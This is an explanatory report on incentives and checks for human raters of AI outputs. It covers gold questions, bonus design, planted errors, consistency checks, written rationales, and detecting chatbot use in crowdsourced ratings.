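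The agreed mark for a sum in a mathematics paper is close to a fact, but the agreed mark for an essay is the opinion of experienced people, and a marker who disagrees may have noticed something they missed. Exam boards still have a good reason to enforce the agreed mark, because two candidates who write equally good essays should get the same grade. That requires markers to apply one standard, even a debatable one. An AI developer that wants to know what different people prefer has no such reason and would lose information by making its raters agree.

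Seeding can make marking more accurate by identifying weak markers for removal, even if no individual marker improves. Suppose eight markers give the right mark 90% of the time and two give it 60% of the time. Together they are right 84% of the time. If the board removes the two weak markers and gives their scripts to the other eight, the figure rises to 90%. To find out whether seeding also makes individual markers more accurate, a board would have to compare the same markers with and without seeds, or assign seeds to some markers at random. An AI company that drops raters who fail its gold questions has the same problem explaining why its ratings have improved.

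## How well do gold questions hold raters to account?

Gold questions are tasks with known answers, hidden among a rater's ordinary tasks. They apply outcome accountability to a sample of her work. If she treats every task the same way, her accuracy on the sample estimates her accuracy on the rest. The check takes little work because nobody has to review her ordinary ratings. How much it reveals depends on how many gold questions she gets and how her employer chooses them.

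### How many gold questions does an employer need?

Suppose a rater attends to a share θ of her tasks and picks at random on the rest. Every task has two options, and the gold questions are clear enough that she always gets them right when she attends. She then gets each gold question right with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2 = (1 + θ)/2, and all n of them right with probability ((1 + θ)/2)ⁿ.

| Share of tasks she attends to | Gets 2 out of 2 | Gets 20 out of 20 | Gets at least 18 out of 20 |
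|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1 in a million | 0.02% |
| Half | 56% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 80% | 81% | 12% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 92% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two gold questions are a weak filter, since someone who guesses on everything passes a quarter of the time. Twenty will catch almost everyone who guesses on half the tasks, but requiring a perfect score would also fail many honest raters. A rater who attends to every task but misreads one in twenty would fail nearly two times in three, since her chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

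Gold questions can't distinguish a careful rater who is right 95% of the time from someone who guesses on a tenth of the tasks, because that person is also right 95% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 18 out of 20 lets the careful rater pass 92% of the time and still stops most people who guess on half the tasks.

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites an older rule of thumb from research on tasks such as estimating prices, which sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels. A rater who produces 1,000 labels would get about 32.

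### Drifting towards the pass mark

Companies pay bonuses to change a rater's attention, which the table treats as fixed. Liu, Cai and colleagues study this with a principal-agent model, in which a company pays a rater whose effort it cannot see. The company first announces a base payment, a bonus and a test on n gold questions. The rater then chooses her effort θ. The company estimates θ from her gold answers and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark.

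The rater picks the effort that best balances her expected pay against the burden of working. In the model, each further bit of effort is at least as burdensome to her as the last, and each further dollar is worth less to her than the last. The second assumption means that she dislikes gambles, so the company has to pay her extra to accept a bonus that she might miss through bad luck. If the company could see her effort, it could pay a fixed wage for the level it wanted and avoid this extra cost.

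A longer test reduces the role of luck, but it also lets a rater judge how much she can safely slack off. A rater who attends to every task and never slips is certain to pass a test with a 90% pass mark. If she starts guessing on one task in ten, her chance of passing falls to 92% on a 20-question test, but only to 99.9% on a 200-question test. The longer test measures her accuracy more precisely, so she can be surer of passing with only slightly more effort than the pass mark requires.

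The mathematics is simplest when each gold task yields a quality score that varies around θ with a standard deviation of 1, as it might if raters wrote answers instead of choosing between them. With a bonus W and a pass mark m, a little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate

W √(n/2π) e^(−n(θ − m)²/2).

The expected bonus a rater gains from a little more effort follows a bell curve centred on the pass mark, which gets taller and narrower as the number of gold questions, n, grows. Well above the mark, more effort earns her almost nothing. She stops adding effort where the curve has fallen to the cost of a little more. If the bonus is about 2.5 times that cost per unit of effort, she stops √(ln n / n) above the mark.

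| Gold tasks | Her margin above the pass mark | Chance she misses the bonus | Chance if she had kept the first margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1,600 | 0.07 | 0.3% | Practically zero |

If the rater's effort stayed the same as the test got longer, her chance of missing the bonus would shrink exponentially. But she moves closer to the pass mark, so the noise in her pay shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of tasks in the test. Increasing the test from 100 tasks to 400 cuts the noise by a factor of a little over two. The company can raise the pass mark to keep her effort at the level it wants, but she will still be working close to the mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no all-or-nothing bonus that produces the desired effort can improve on this rate.

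In a talk on crowdsourcing, Ipeirotis (2011) objected that a pass threshold gives good workers no reason to do more than meet it and leads employers to fire decent workers who fall slightly short. He proposed scaling pay to estimated quality instead.

Under this scheme, if an employer needs three mediocre raters to match one who meets its standard, each of the three would earn a reduced rate. But everyone above the standard would earn the same full rate, so the scheme does more to help decent workers than to encourage excellent work.

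Pay that rises steadily with measured quality has no pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the company's loss from not seeing effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so making the test four times as long cuts the loss to a quarter. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus, because a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much effort the rater chooses.

This assumes that the rater knows the pass mark and can judge how far above it she is. A rater who doesn't know the mark, or who takes pride in the work, may not drift.

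### Choosing questions by certainty

According to the model, gold questions should have clear answers and resemble ordinary tasks, because they become less effective if raters can recognise them. Liu, Cai and colleagues find suitable questions cheaply by using a reward model's estimate, p, of the probability that people prefer the first response. They measure certainty as 2 × |p − ½|, which is 0 when either response is equally likely to be preferred and 1 when the preference is certain. A one-point difference in reward score gives a certainty of 0.46, and a five-point difference gives 0.99. The employer takes the questions with the highest certainty and can have experts remove any bad ones.

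In one study, 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, each saw nine pairs of AI responses to risky requests and picked the safer response in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The instructions said that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions.

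For 45 people, the gold questions were two ordinary pairs of responses on which a reward model's confidence was above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added one-sentence instruction on which response to select. The table shows how accurate people were on the seven remaining questions.

| Gold questions | People who got both right | People who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
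| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the gold questions also tended to do better work elsewhere. With ordinary-looking questions, those who passed got about 0.8 more of the seven right than those who failed. An employer could use the gold question results to decide whose ratings to keep.

The comparison between the two kinds of gold question is much weaker. The two gaps differ by four points, but with seven questions per person and 45 people per group, that difference has a standard error of at least five points. The instructed version was also at a disadvantage because its added sentence named a response at random, so someone who overlooked the sentence and chose the safer response would still pass each question about half the time.

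### Do gold questions make raters try harder?

Liu, Cai and colleagues interpret the larger gap as a sign that ordinary-looking gold questions have more influence on how raters behave. Their experiment cannot show this, because every rater was given gold questions and offered the same bonus. As with pre-marked exam scripts, showing that gold questions change effort would require a comparison group without them.

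In practice, such questions are also often used to sort raters. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that judge answers about long videos, made 10% of its human raters' tasks trivial questions and discarded all ratings from anyone who failed.

Better evidence about effort comes from image labelling. Hettiachchi and colleagues had online workers draw boxes around every face in photographs, with as many as 14 faces in one image. Accuracy dropped as the number of faces rose. They tried five standard remedies, including extra pay for each face and bonuses after the task, but only "visible gold" helped. With visible gold, workers learn during the job how accurate they have been on the test items. Workers were about 7% more accurate with a later version, which tied these results to consequences such as warnings and bonuses, than with no visible gold.

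Raters learn from visible gold questions as well as being held to account by them, so the improvement may come from the feedback rather than the accountability. The result is still useful to an employer whose raters never hear whether they were right. When a rater chooses the wrong date for the Suez Canal, the employer could show her the correct date and explain that accuracy comes before style.

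Bonuses alone have had mixed results. Hettiachchi and colleagues review early crowdsourcing studies in which higher pay did not raise quality, and later ones in which it did on tasks where more time or effort produces better work. Looking up a date is such a task, but choosing the better of two poems may not be. The later studies also found that higher pay mainly affected workers who were neither very engaged nor very disengaged. Liu, Cai and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Harris in which rewards based on gold questions made workers more accurate.

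### The polished wrong answer

Gold questions chosen for their certainty are poor tests of the mistake that matters most in the Suez example. If raters have often preferred elegant paragraphs with wrong dates, a reward model trained on their choices will score such paragraphs highly too. If the model scored the answer that says 1859 three points above the other, that would imply a 95% chance that people prefer it. The pair could then become a gold question with the wrong answer marked as correct, and a rater who looked up the date would fail it.

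Experts who screen the questions can prevent this if they look up the date themselves. But even when every gold answer is correct, the questions with the most certain answers are those where one response is obviously better. A rater who skims can pass them and still miss a false date in a well-written response. Choosing questions for certainty also makes them easier than most ordinary tasks, which gold questions are required to resemble.

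Liu, Cai and colleagues checked their reward model against six preference datasets. For most of them, it matched more than 90% of the recorded choices on the tenth of questions where its confidence was highest. This shows the choices were predictable, but not that they were right. In one dataset, the recorded choices came from GPT-4's ratings, not from people.

### Planting errors

An employer can instead put a mistake into a sound answer, and so know which version is worse without using a reward model or a vote. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale to test AI judges. Language models summarised experiments from published machine-learning papers and wrote a second version of each summary with one flaw in the method. The typical summary had about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. Automatic checks removed pairs in which the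 change made no real difference or the wording revealed it.

The AI judges had to pick the sounder version, and a pair counted only if they chose correctly with the versions in both orders. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and the two best models scored 78–79%. When models chose the flawed version, it was often because it looked more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. In one case, a model preferred a design that leaked information it shouldn't have, because the design disclosed the leak. Certainty-based gold questions tend to leave out attractive mistakes like these.

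The judges were AI models, so their scores are weak evidence of how often human raters would be fooled. Ebadian and colleagues also had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 of the pairs, but this was to check the answer key, and they told the reviewers that one version in each pair had been altered. From these reviews they estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Most of the other pairs contained a real change that reviewers considered a reasonable alternative or a debatable concern.

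The answer key was least reliable on the hardest questions. Among reviewed pairs that all three of the strongest models in this part of the study got wrong, only 66% were valid, compared with 93% of those that at least two got right. An employer who keeps only the questions that most raters fail will therefore end up with many that have bad answers.

A bad answer key can cost a good rater her bonus. Suppose a rater is always right on valid questions and right half the time on invalid ones. She would get at least 18 out of 20 about 84% of the time if 86% of the questions were valid, but only 31% of the time if 66% were. Before tying pay to planted errors, an employer should have people check the questions and drop those on which they disagree.

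It is also hard to make the errors subtle enough. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers used a list of 62 types of error to insert ten errors into each of ten psychology papers. AI models caught the first set so easily that the test was useless. To make better errors, the researchers had to delete text as well as add mistakes, so that a reviewer would have to notice that something important was missing. An employer of AI raters could do the same by taking a good answer about a medicine and deleting the warning that it is unsafe during pregnancy.

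Planted errors alone reveal misses but not false alarms, so the employer would also have to mix in sound answers.

For pairs of answers, where the error goes also matters. If the employer copies the elegant paragraph about the canal and changes only the date, both versions are equally elegant, and the rater only has to check which year is right. To test whether style misleads her, the employer has to put the error in the better-written of two different answers. The answer key then depends on a judgment that the right date outweighs the better prose, so the employer should state this in the guidelines.

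Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes chatbots make. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark that Ebadian and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by using real errors from papers that were later corrected or retracted. An AI developer could similarly reuse chatbot answers that turned out to be wrong, but it would have to wait for someone to discover the mistakes.

### When the AI is nearly always right

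Planted errors become more useful as AI systems improve. In many labelling jobs, an AI model proposes a label and a person checks it. Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that paying the checker for accuracy gets more expensive as the AI improves, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on that result.

A rater who approves everything is as accurate as the AI, so checking improves her accuracy only when the AI is wrong. Suppose checking an item takes effort worth 5 cents to her and always reveals any error. If the AI is right 95% of the time, only one check in twenty changes her label, so a correct label has to pay at least $1 more than a wrong one to make checking worthwhile. The difference has to be at least $5 if the AI is right 99% of the time, and at least $50 if it is right 99.9% of the time.

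The paper's solution is to add "sentinel tasks", which pay a separate bonus for good performance. These can keep people working, at a limited cost, even when the AI is almost perfect. Planted errors could serve as sentinel tasks. If 5% of the items contain a planted error and the rater can't tell which, paying her $1 for each one she catches makes checking worthwhile however good the AI is.

### Comparing a rater with herself

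No one can plant a factual error in a pure question of taste, such as which of two birthday poems is better. For such questions, an employer can compare raters with one another statistically, which economists call peer prediction. The employer can also use the self-consistency check that Liu, Wang and colleagues propose, showing a rater some comparisons twice and counting how often she makes the same choice.

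If she picks at random, her two choices match half the time. If she attends, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. A rater who attends to a share θ of her tasks therefore agrees with herself at a rate of

½ + θ(1 − δ)/2.

With δ at 0.1, full attention gives 95% agreement, attending to 80% of tasks gives 86%, and pure guessing gives 50%.

Comparing her with an expert can be far less informative. If 60% of people prefer the first poem, and the expert also has a 60% chance of preferring it, an attentive rater will agree with the expert 52% of the time and one who guesses will agree 50% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 of a rater's choices to judge with reasonable confidence whether she is paying attention. If she makes 1,000 choices a week, that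 could be as much as about half of a week's work, and the company might do as well to pay the expert to rate instead.

Checking self-consistency required fewer items in these comparisons, especially where people's preferences were close to evenly split. These results come from theory and simulation and depend on how often attentive people change their minds. An agreement rate of 86% could mean that a rater attends to 80% of her tasks and sometimes changes her mind, or that she attends to 72% and never does. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that inconsistent ratings can come from people who have no settled opinion or from the way researchers measure opinions. Docking a rater's pay for inconsistency could therefore punish her for finding a choice difficult.

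A bonus for consistency also gives careless raters a reason to adopt a rule such as always picking the longer answer, which makes their ratings perfectly consistent. The employer could catch them with gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better, but only if it thought to test for that shortcut.

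## What does checking a rater's reasoning reveal?

Gold questions and repeated comparisons test a rater's choices but don't show how she made them. To find out, an employer can require written reasons, give her a checklist of steps, log what she does on screen, or have a reviewer read a sample of her work. All of these methods work even on questions with no known answer.

Suppose two raters must choose between an answer that says the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and one that correctly says 1869. The first rater looks up the date in a book with a misprint and chooses 1859. The second guesses and chooses 1869. In a spot check, a reviewer who asks only which answer they chose would fault the first rater, but a reviewer who also asks how they chose would learn that the second had guessed.

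| The reviewer asks | Misled by a misprint | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| Did she open a source that gives the date? | Pass | Fail |
| Does the source support her choice? | Pass | Fail |
| Is the date right? | Fail | Pass |
| Would I have chosen the same answer? | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff when it screened raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers said openly that they were training the model on their own preferences, so they needed to test for agreement.

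### Copying out the evidence

The best evidence that asking for reasons can improve ratings comes from work on search engines. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid online workers 5 cents to judge how relevant a web page was to a search. In one version of the task, workers gave only a judgment on a four-point scale. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. For each version, the researchers collected five judgments on each of 700 pages and compared them with an existing answer key.

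| | Judgment only | Judgment and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came from requiring workers to supply one, though some of it may have come from careless workers avoiding the version that asked for more. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks took about 29 seconds per task with an excerpt and 27 without. Only 8% of workers completed that many, and newcomers took longer to get used to finding excerpts.

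*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, suggests that finding a believable excerpt for a random answer takes at least as much effort as judging the page honestly. Requiring an excerpt also makes people look at the evidence, which may be why it helped here but not in the bug experiments, where everyone could already see all the clues.

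Software can check that an excerpt appears on the page, which it can't do with free-form reasons. But about 10% of the time, workers typed a stock phrase instead of an excerpt because nothing on the page supported their judgment. A rater of AI answers would have the same difficulty if she preferred one answer because the other left out a safety warning.

Excerpts can also show whose judgments to trust. McDonnell and colleagues compared the excerpts for each page and kept only the judgments whose excerpts closely matched another rater's. This raised the accuracy of the combined judgments from 92% to 96%.

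In a third version, reviewers saw a worker's judgment and excerpt and could confirm or change the judgment. The paper reports that review fixed 82% of the errors and introduced none, which would raise accuracy from 78% to 96%. But it also reports an accuracy of only 85% with one worker and one reviewer, and 96% with one worker and four reviewers. A single reviewer may therefore fix fewer than 82% of the errors.

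Reading the excerpt a rater copied can reveal a slip that the rating alone would not show. One worker marked a page about adopting dogs as "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but copied a passage that showed the page was relevant. The reviewer guessed that the worker had clicked the wrong button.

People who write gold questions should give reasons too. In a pilot study, the workers and one of the researchers agreed with one another but not with the official answers. The official answers came without reasons, so the researchers never found out why they differed. If an employer publishes a reason for each gold answer, a rater who fails the question can challenge it.

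### Do reasons help with preference comparisons?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether requiring reasons improves preference comparisons. The result for search engines may not carry over, because a web page's relevance to a search is fairly objective, whereas *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often form preferences on the spot from cues in the question. Asking raters for reasons could help them make up their minds, or it could be another cue that sways them.

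In the same paper, removing the most inconsistent raters from preference data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. So if requiring reasons made some raters quit, the results could change even if nobody judged any better. To separate the effect of raters quitting from any improvement in judgment, an employer could ask for reasons on a random half of each rater's tasks.

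People who are required to write an explanation can still write a useless one. The CoS-E dataset contains explanations that online workers wrote for answers to common-sense questions. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] attached to 119 of 1,221 questions, although it made sense for only one. *REV* (2022), which presents an automated way to score explanations, describes many other explanations in the dataset as noisy or uninformative.

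Some managers may ask raters for justifications that don't show a reviewer how the raters chose. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account of rating AI responses, describes a project manager who wanted raters to copy their justifications word for word from the scoring guide, though this is only one person's story.

Detailed checklists can still leave raters unsure. McDonnell and colleagues first gave workers specific definitions and examples for each level of relevance. Workers disliked the reading and still weren't sure where some pages belonged, and each new batch of pages raised more borderline cases. The researchers switched to short instructions with plainly named categories. They point out that Google's very long guidelines for search raters still used the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times. A checklist probably works best for steps that always apply, such as opening the source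 to check a date.

### Clicks, scrolls and time

An employer can also log how raters work. *Instrumenting the Crowd* (Rzeszotarski and Kittur, 2011) recorded online workers' clicks, scrolls and key presses, graded each worker pass or fail for overall accuracy, and trained a model to predict that grade from the recorded behaviour. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) applied the idea to judgments of search results, using workers' behaviour to decide how to combine their labels and how many to collect.

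Like the tournament's behaviour score, these methods need some workers whose accuracy the employer already knows, and the methods may fail once raters learn what the employer measures.

The time a rater spends on a task is especially hard to interpret. The experienced workers in the search study became much faster over their first 20 tasks, so a quick judgment can reflect practice as well as carelessness. An employer could compare a rater's speed with that of others who have done about as many tasks.

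### Reasons written after the choice

A rater may choose on a first impression and look for reasons afterwards. People can also write reasons for answers they didn't reach themselves. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) reports that researchers who collect rationales usually give people the correct answer and ask them to justify it.

Reviewers can't easily tell a justification written after the fact from the real reason for a judgment. In *RORA* (2024), three people graded each AI-written explanation. They judged whether it justified the given answer and, if it did, how much information it added. These are reasonable questions to ask about an explanation, but a well-argued defence of a snap judgment could get full marks on both.

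Changing the order of the task should help. An employer's form could require the rater to enter the sentence that gives the canal's opening date before she chooses an answer. She might already favour one, but she would see the evidence while she could still change her mind.

Reviewers could also ask what would have changed a rater's choice. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* used a similar test, asking people to mark the words whose removal would make them less confident in their answer. If a rater says she chose an answer because of the date, but would have chosen it whatever the date was, she has not given her real reason.

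### Reviewers who know the answer

Reviewers tend to judge the same reasoning more harshly when they know it led to a bad result. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people, who also rated decisions more favourably after a success than after a failure.

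The original participants judged decisions with both good and bad results, while each person in the replication saw only one kind. The replication is closer to a reviewer's job, because a reviewer sees only one result and can't notice that she would have marked the same work differently if the result had been different. The finding that superiors penalise auditors whose justified checks uncover no error is also consistent with outcome bias.

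Outcome bias can make a rater's process score depend partly on whether the rater's answer was correct. A reviewer who knows that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 may call a rater careless for relying on a book that misprinted the date, even though she would have praised the same research if the book had been right.

The employer can prevent some of this by having the reviewer mark the reasoning before she sees the right answer. The tournament's researchers took a similar precaution when they removed the probabilities from forecasters' comments. But a reviewer who doesn't know the answer may miss a false claim, so she should then check the facts and give a separate mark for accuracy, without changing her first.

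This won't work if the reviewer already knows the date. An employer can measure the effect of such knowledge by showing two groups of reviewers the same record of a rater's work, telling one group that the rater's choice was right and the other that it was wrong. Any difference between the groups' average marks beyond what chance would produce is outcome bias.

### Reviewers who disagree

Individual graders often disagreed about the quality of intelligence reports and forecasters' explanations. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often reviewers agree when they grade human raters' reasoning about AI outputs, but the raters often disagree about which output is better. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites older figures of 76% agreement among OpenAI's raters and 63% among Anthropic's.

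Two people picking at random would agree half the time, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A reviewer who agreed with raters that often would disagree with an ordinary rater on about seven out of 20 comparisons, and that rater would fall short of InstructGPT's 75% cutoff.

Reviewers may agree more if they have specific evidence to check. In the search study, agreement between reviewers who saw a worker's judgment and excerpt was 0.85, though part of this agreement may have come from seeing the same first judgment, which could have influenced them all in the same way. Narrow questions should also help, because two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a copied sentence gives the canal's opening date than on whether the rater's research was thorough. Reviewers may miss problems that the questions don't cover, so an employer could add one open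 question and average several reviewers' marks on it.

### Reasons written by a chatbot

Asking for reasons discourages guessing only if a believable reason takes some work, and a chatbot can write one in seconds. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often paid online workers get help from a chatbot. It compares the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their work on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and the share did not noticeably rise. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

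The true figure may be higher in jobs that require written reasons, because the 1% covers every kind of study, including those with nothing to write. It also covers only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the people who donated their histories said they used another AI service more than once a month. But people who use ChatGPT every week may rely on it more than other workers do, which would make the figure too high.

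Other estimates vary by platform and task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports suspected AI-written answers from fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in a 2025 survey about drones. Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about their own studies. Of 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. None of these figures comes from contractors who rate AI outputs for a living, but one such contractor told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time".

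Employers can't solve the problem by asking only for ratings, because about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

Unusually fast work is an unreliable sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 counted speed as a sign of it, and reviewers on OpenAI projects do too. Yet Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in submissions that took longer. This may be because longer studies offer more chances to use a chatbot, but an employer who looks only for fast work will still miss much of the AI use.

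Copying and pasting is a better sign, according to Xu and Malkin. But it also has innocent uses, and the workers in the search study had to do it. An employer who asks for excerpts therefore has to check where the pasted text came from. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that also flags people who pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The tool would still miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

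AI use also changes what it means when two raters give similar reasons. McDonnell and colleagues found that matching excerpts were a sign of accuracy. Two raters who copy the same sentence from a source may both have found the evidence. However, 14 of the 44 researchers treated similar answers from different workers as a sign of AI use, and workers who write nearly the same paragraph may have asked the same chatbot. If chatbots also choose the excerpts, matching excerpts will no longer show that both raters read the page.

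A chatbot's reasons can also influence the rating. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI-written rationales changed how plausible people found an answer. If a rater asks a chatbot to defend the elegant paragraph about the canal, both she and her reviewer may come to believe the wrong date.

Asking people not to use AI seems to help a little. Prolific tells researchers that clear instructions with an explanation reduced AI use from 10.9% to 7.1% in one study. It also says that blocking copy and paste and showing text as an image together nearly halved AI use. But blocking paste lowered the quality of answers in Xu and Malkin's work on Mechanical Turk, and it would also prevent raters from pasting excerpts.

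A ban on AI does little if nobody enforces it. In studies that explicitly prohibited AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision, and the researchers paid for all 60. Because a few people account for most of the AI use, an employer could look for repeated signs of it from the same rater and then ask her to explain some recent choices aloud. That would be closer to the interviews that process-accountable participants expected in the experiments, and harder to hand over to a chatbot.

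### Can AI grade the reasons?

An AI system could read every rater's reasons instead of a sample, but there seems to be no published measure of how well its grades would match human reviewers'. The closest figure comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who had an OpenAI model judge whether ChatGPT had helped with each submission. On 100 submissions, its agreement with human judgments was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is better than individual human graders managed on intelligence reports, but judging whether someone used ChatGPT is simpler than judging whether they reasoned well.

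In a harder reading task, Velutharambath and colleagues asked a language model to find the main themes in 127 written answers that two of the researchers had also read. Most of the model's themes matched theirs, and the researchers added two of its themes to their own list of 26. But the model split many themes into near-duplicates.

Agreement with people is also an imperfect test of an AI grader. A language model's scores for the tournament explanations predicted accuracy better than the human readers' ratings did. If its scores had matched the readers' ratings exactly, they would have predicted accuracy no better than those ratings.

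When cheating is rare, even an accurate checker for AI use can flag many honest raters. If 100 of 10,000 submissions had AI help, a checker that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 assisted submissions and 99 honest ones. Counting flags across each rater's whole record works much better, because an honest rater with 200 submissions would get about two flags, while one who used AI for half of them would get about 91.

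AI graders may also accept a polished defence of a wrong answer, since *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that AI-written rationales swayed language models as well as people. It is safer to use them only to check facts, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the source and states the date the rater relied on, and to have human reviewers judge the quality of the argument. On the OpenAI projects that Cox describes, reviewers can't use AI even for these checks, because the instructions ban all AI use, including for translation.

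## How can raters be scored when the answer comes late or never?

An employer can plant a gold question only if it already knows the answer. For many other ratings, it could pay to find the answer later. Suppose a rater has to say which of two AI answers to a difficult tax question is right. A tax lawyer could find out in half a day, which is too expensive for every rating but affordable for a few. The employer can record all her ratings, have the lawyer check a random sample, and hold back part of her pay until the results come in. Other ratings, such as which of two birthday poems is better, have no right answer, so the employer can only compare her judgment with other people's.

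### How large does the reward have to be?

Suppose that extra care costs the rater $1 an item in time and effort and raises her chance of being right from 70% to 90%. Her employer verifies 5% of her items and pays a reward for each one that turns out to be right. Care then earns her the reward on an extra 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of items, so it pays for itself only if the reward is at least $100. In general, the reward must be at least

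c / (v × d),

where c is the cost of care per item, v is the share of items the employer verifies and d is the gain in accuracy. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derive an equivalent condition for students who grade one another's essays. The chance of a check, multiplied by the extra reward that effort earns in a check, has to cover the cost of the effort.

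| Share of items verified | Smallest reward that makes care worthwhile | Chance that none of 100 items is verified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | 37% |
| 5% | $100 | 0.6% |
| 20% | $25 | Practically zero |
| 100% | $5 | Zero |

A careful rater earns an average reward of $4.50 an item in every row, and the employer can recover some of that by lowering her base pay. But when checks are rare, her income depends heavily on luck, so she may want extra pay for the risk.

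The employer can offer a smaller reward if it checks the items where care improves accuracy most. Suppose 20 items in every 100 are doubtful, and care raises accuracy by 60 points on those and by 10 points on the other 80, still an average of 20. If all five checks are on doubtful items and the rater can't tell which items those are, the necessary reward drops from $100 to about $33. If she can tell, a reward of $7 is enough to make her careful with the doubtful items, but she has no reason to be careful with the rest. The employer therefore also needs some random checks, which are the only ones that give a fair estimate of her overall accuracy.

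Disagreement among raters is the most obvious sign that an item is doubtful, but a rule that checks only disputed items will miss an error that fools every rater, such as the wrong date for the Suez Canal in an elegant paragraph. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao et al., 2020) suggests that using raters' reports to decide what to check could also help catch raters who agree without doing the work. To catch them, the employer would have to check some unanimous answers too.

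Checking the items that raters disagree on also changes their incentive to dissent. If a check can only lead to a reward, a rater who is confident that the majority is wrong gains by saying so, because her dissent makes a check more likely. If a check can only lead to a penalty, she is safer agreeing with the majority.

### Delay and penalties

A reward paid months later is worth less to a rater who may leave first and forfeit it. If she sees a 40% chance of that, a $100 reward has to rise to about $167 to have the same expected value. The employer could avoid this increase by paying raters even after they leave. Late results also teach her little, since she may have repeated a mistake hundreds of times before she hears about it.

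Identifying good raters takes time as well. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the forecasting tournament, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Collecting that many took nine months. An employer that verifies 5% of ratings would need 2,000 ratings from each person to get 100 verified ones.

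Penalties for wrong answers look cheaper than rewards for right ones, but they can give a weaker incentive because an employer can't take back more than it has withheld. Without that limit, the two would in principle give the same incentive. Suppose an employer withholds $500 from a rater who completes 500 items, then verifies 25 of them and deducts $100 for each mistake it finds. Care prevents an average of five mistakes among those 25 items, so without a limit it would save her $500, exactly enough to make up for the extra effort. But the withheld money runs out after five mistakes, and a careless rater makes at least that many about 90% of the time. With the limit, care saves her only about $240, so she is better off skimming. Even a careful rater loses about $245 on average, because she is still wrong 10% of the time.

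### Paying raters to match the majority

Comparing raters' answers is much faster and cheaper than verifying them. The simplest method pays a rater for matching another rater's answer or the answer most raters gave.

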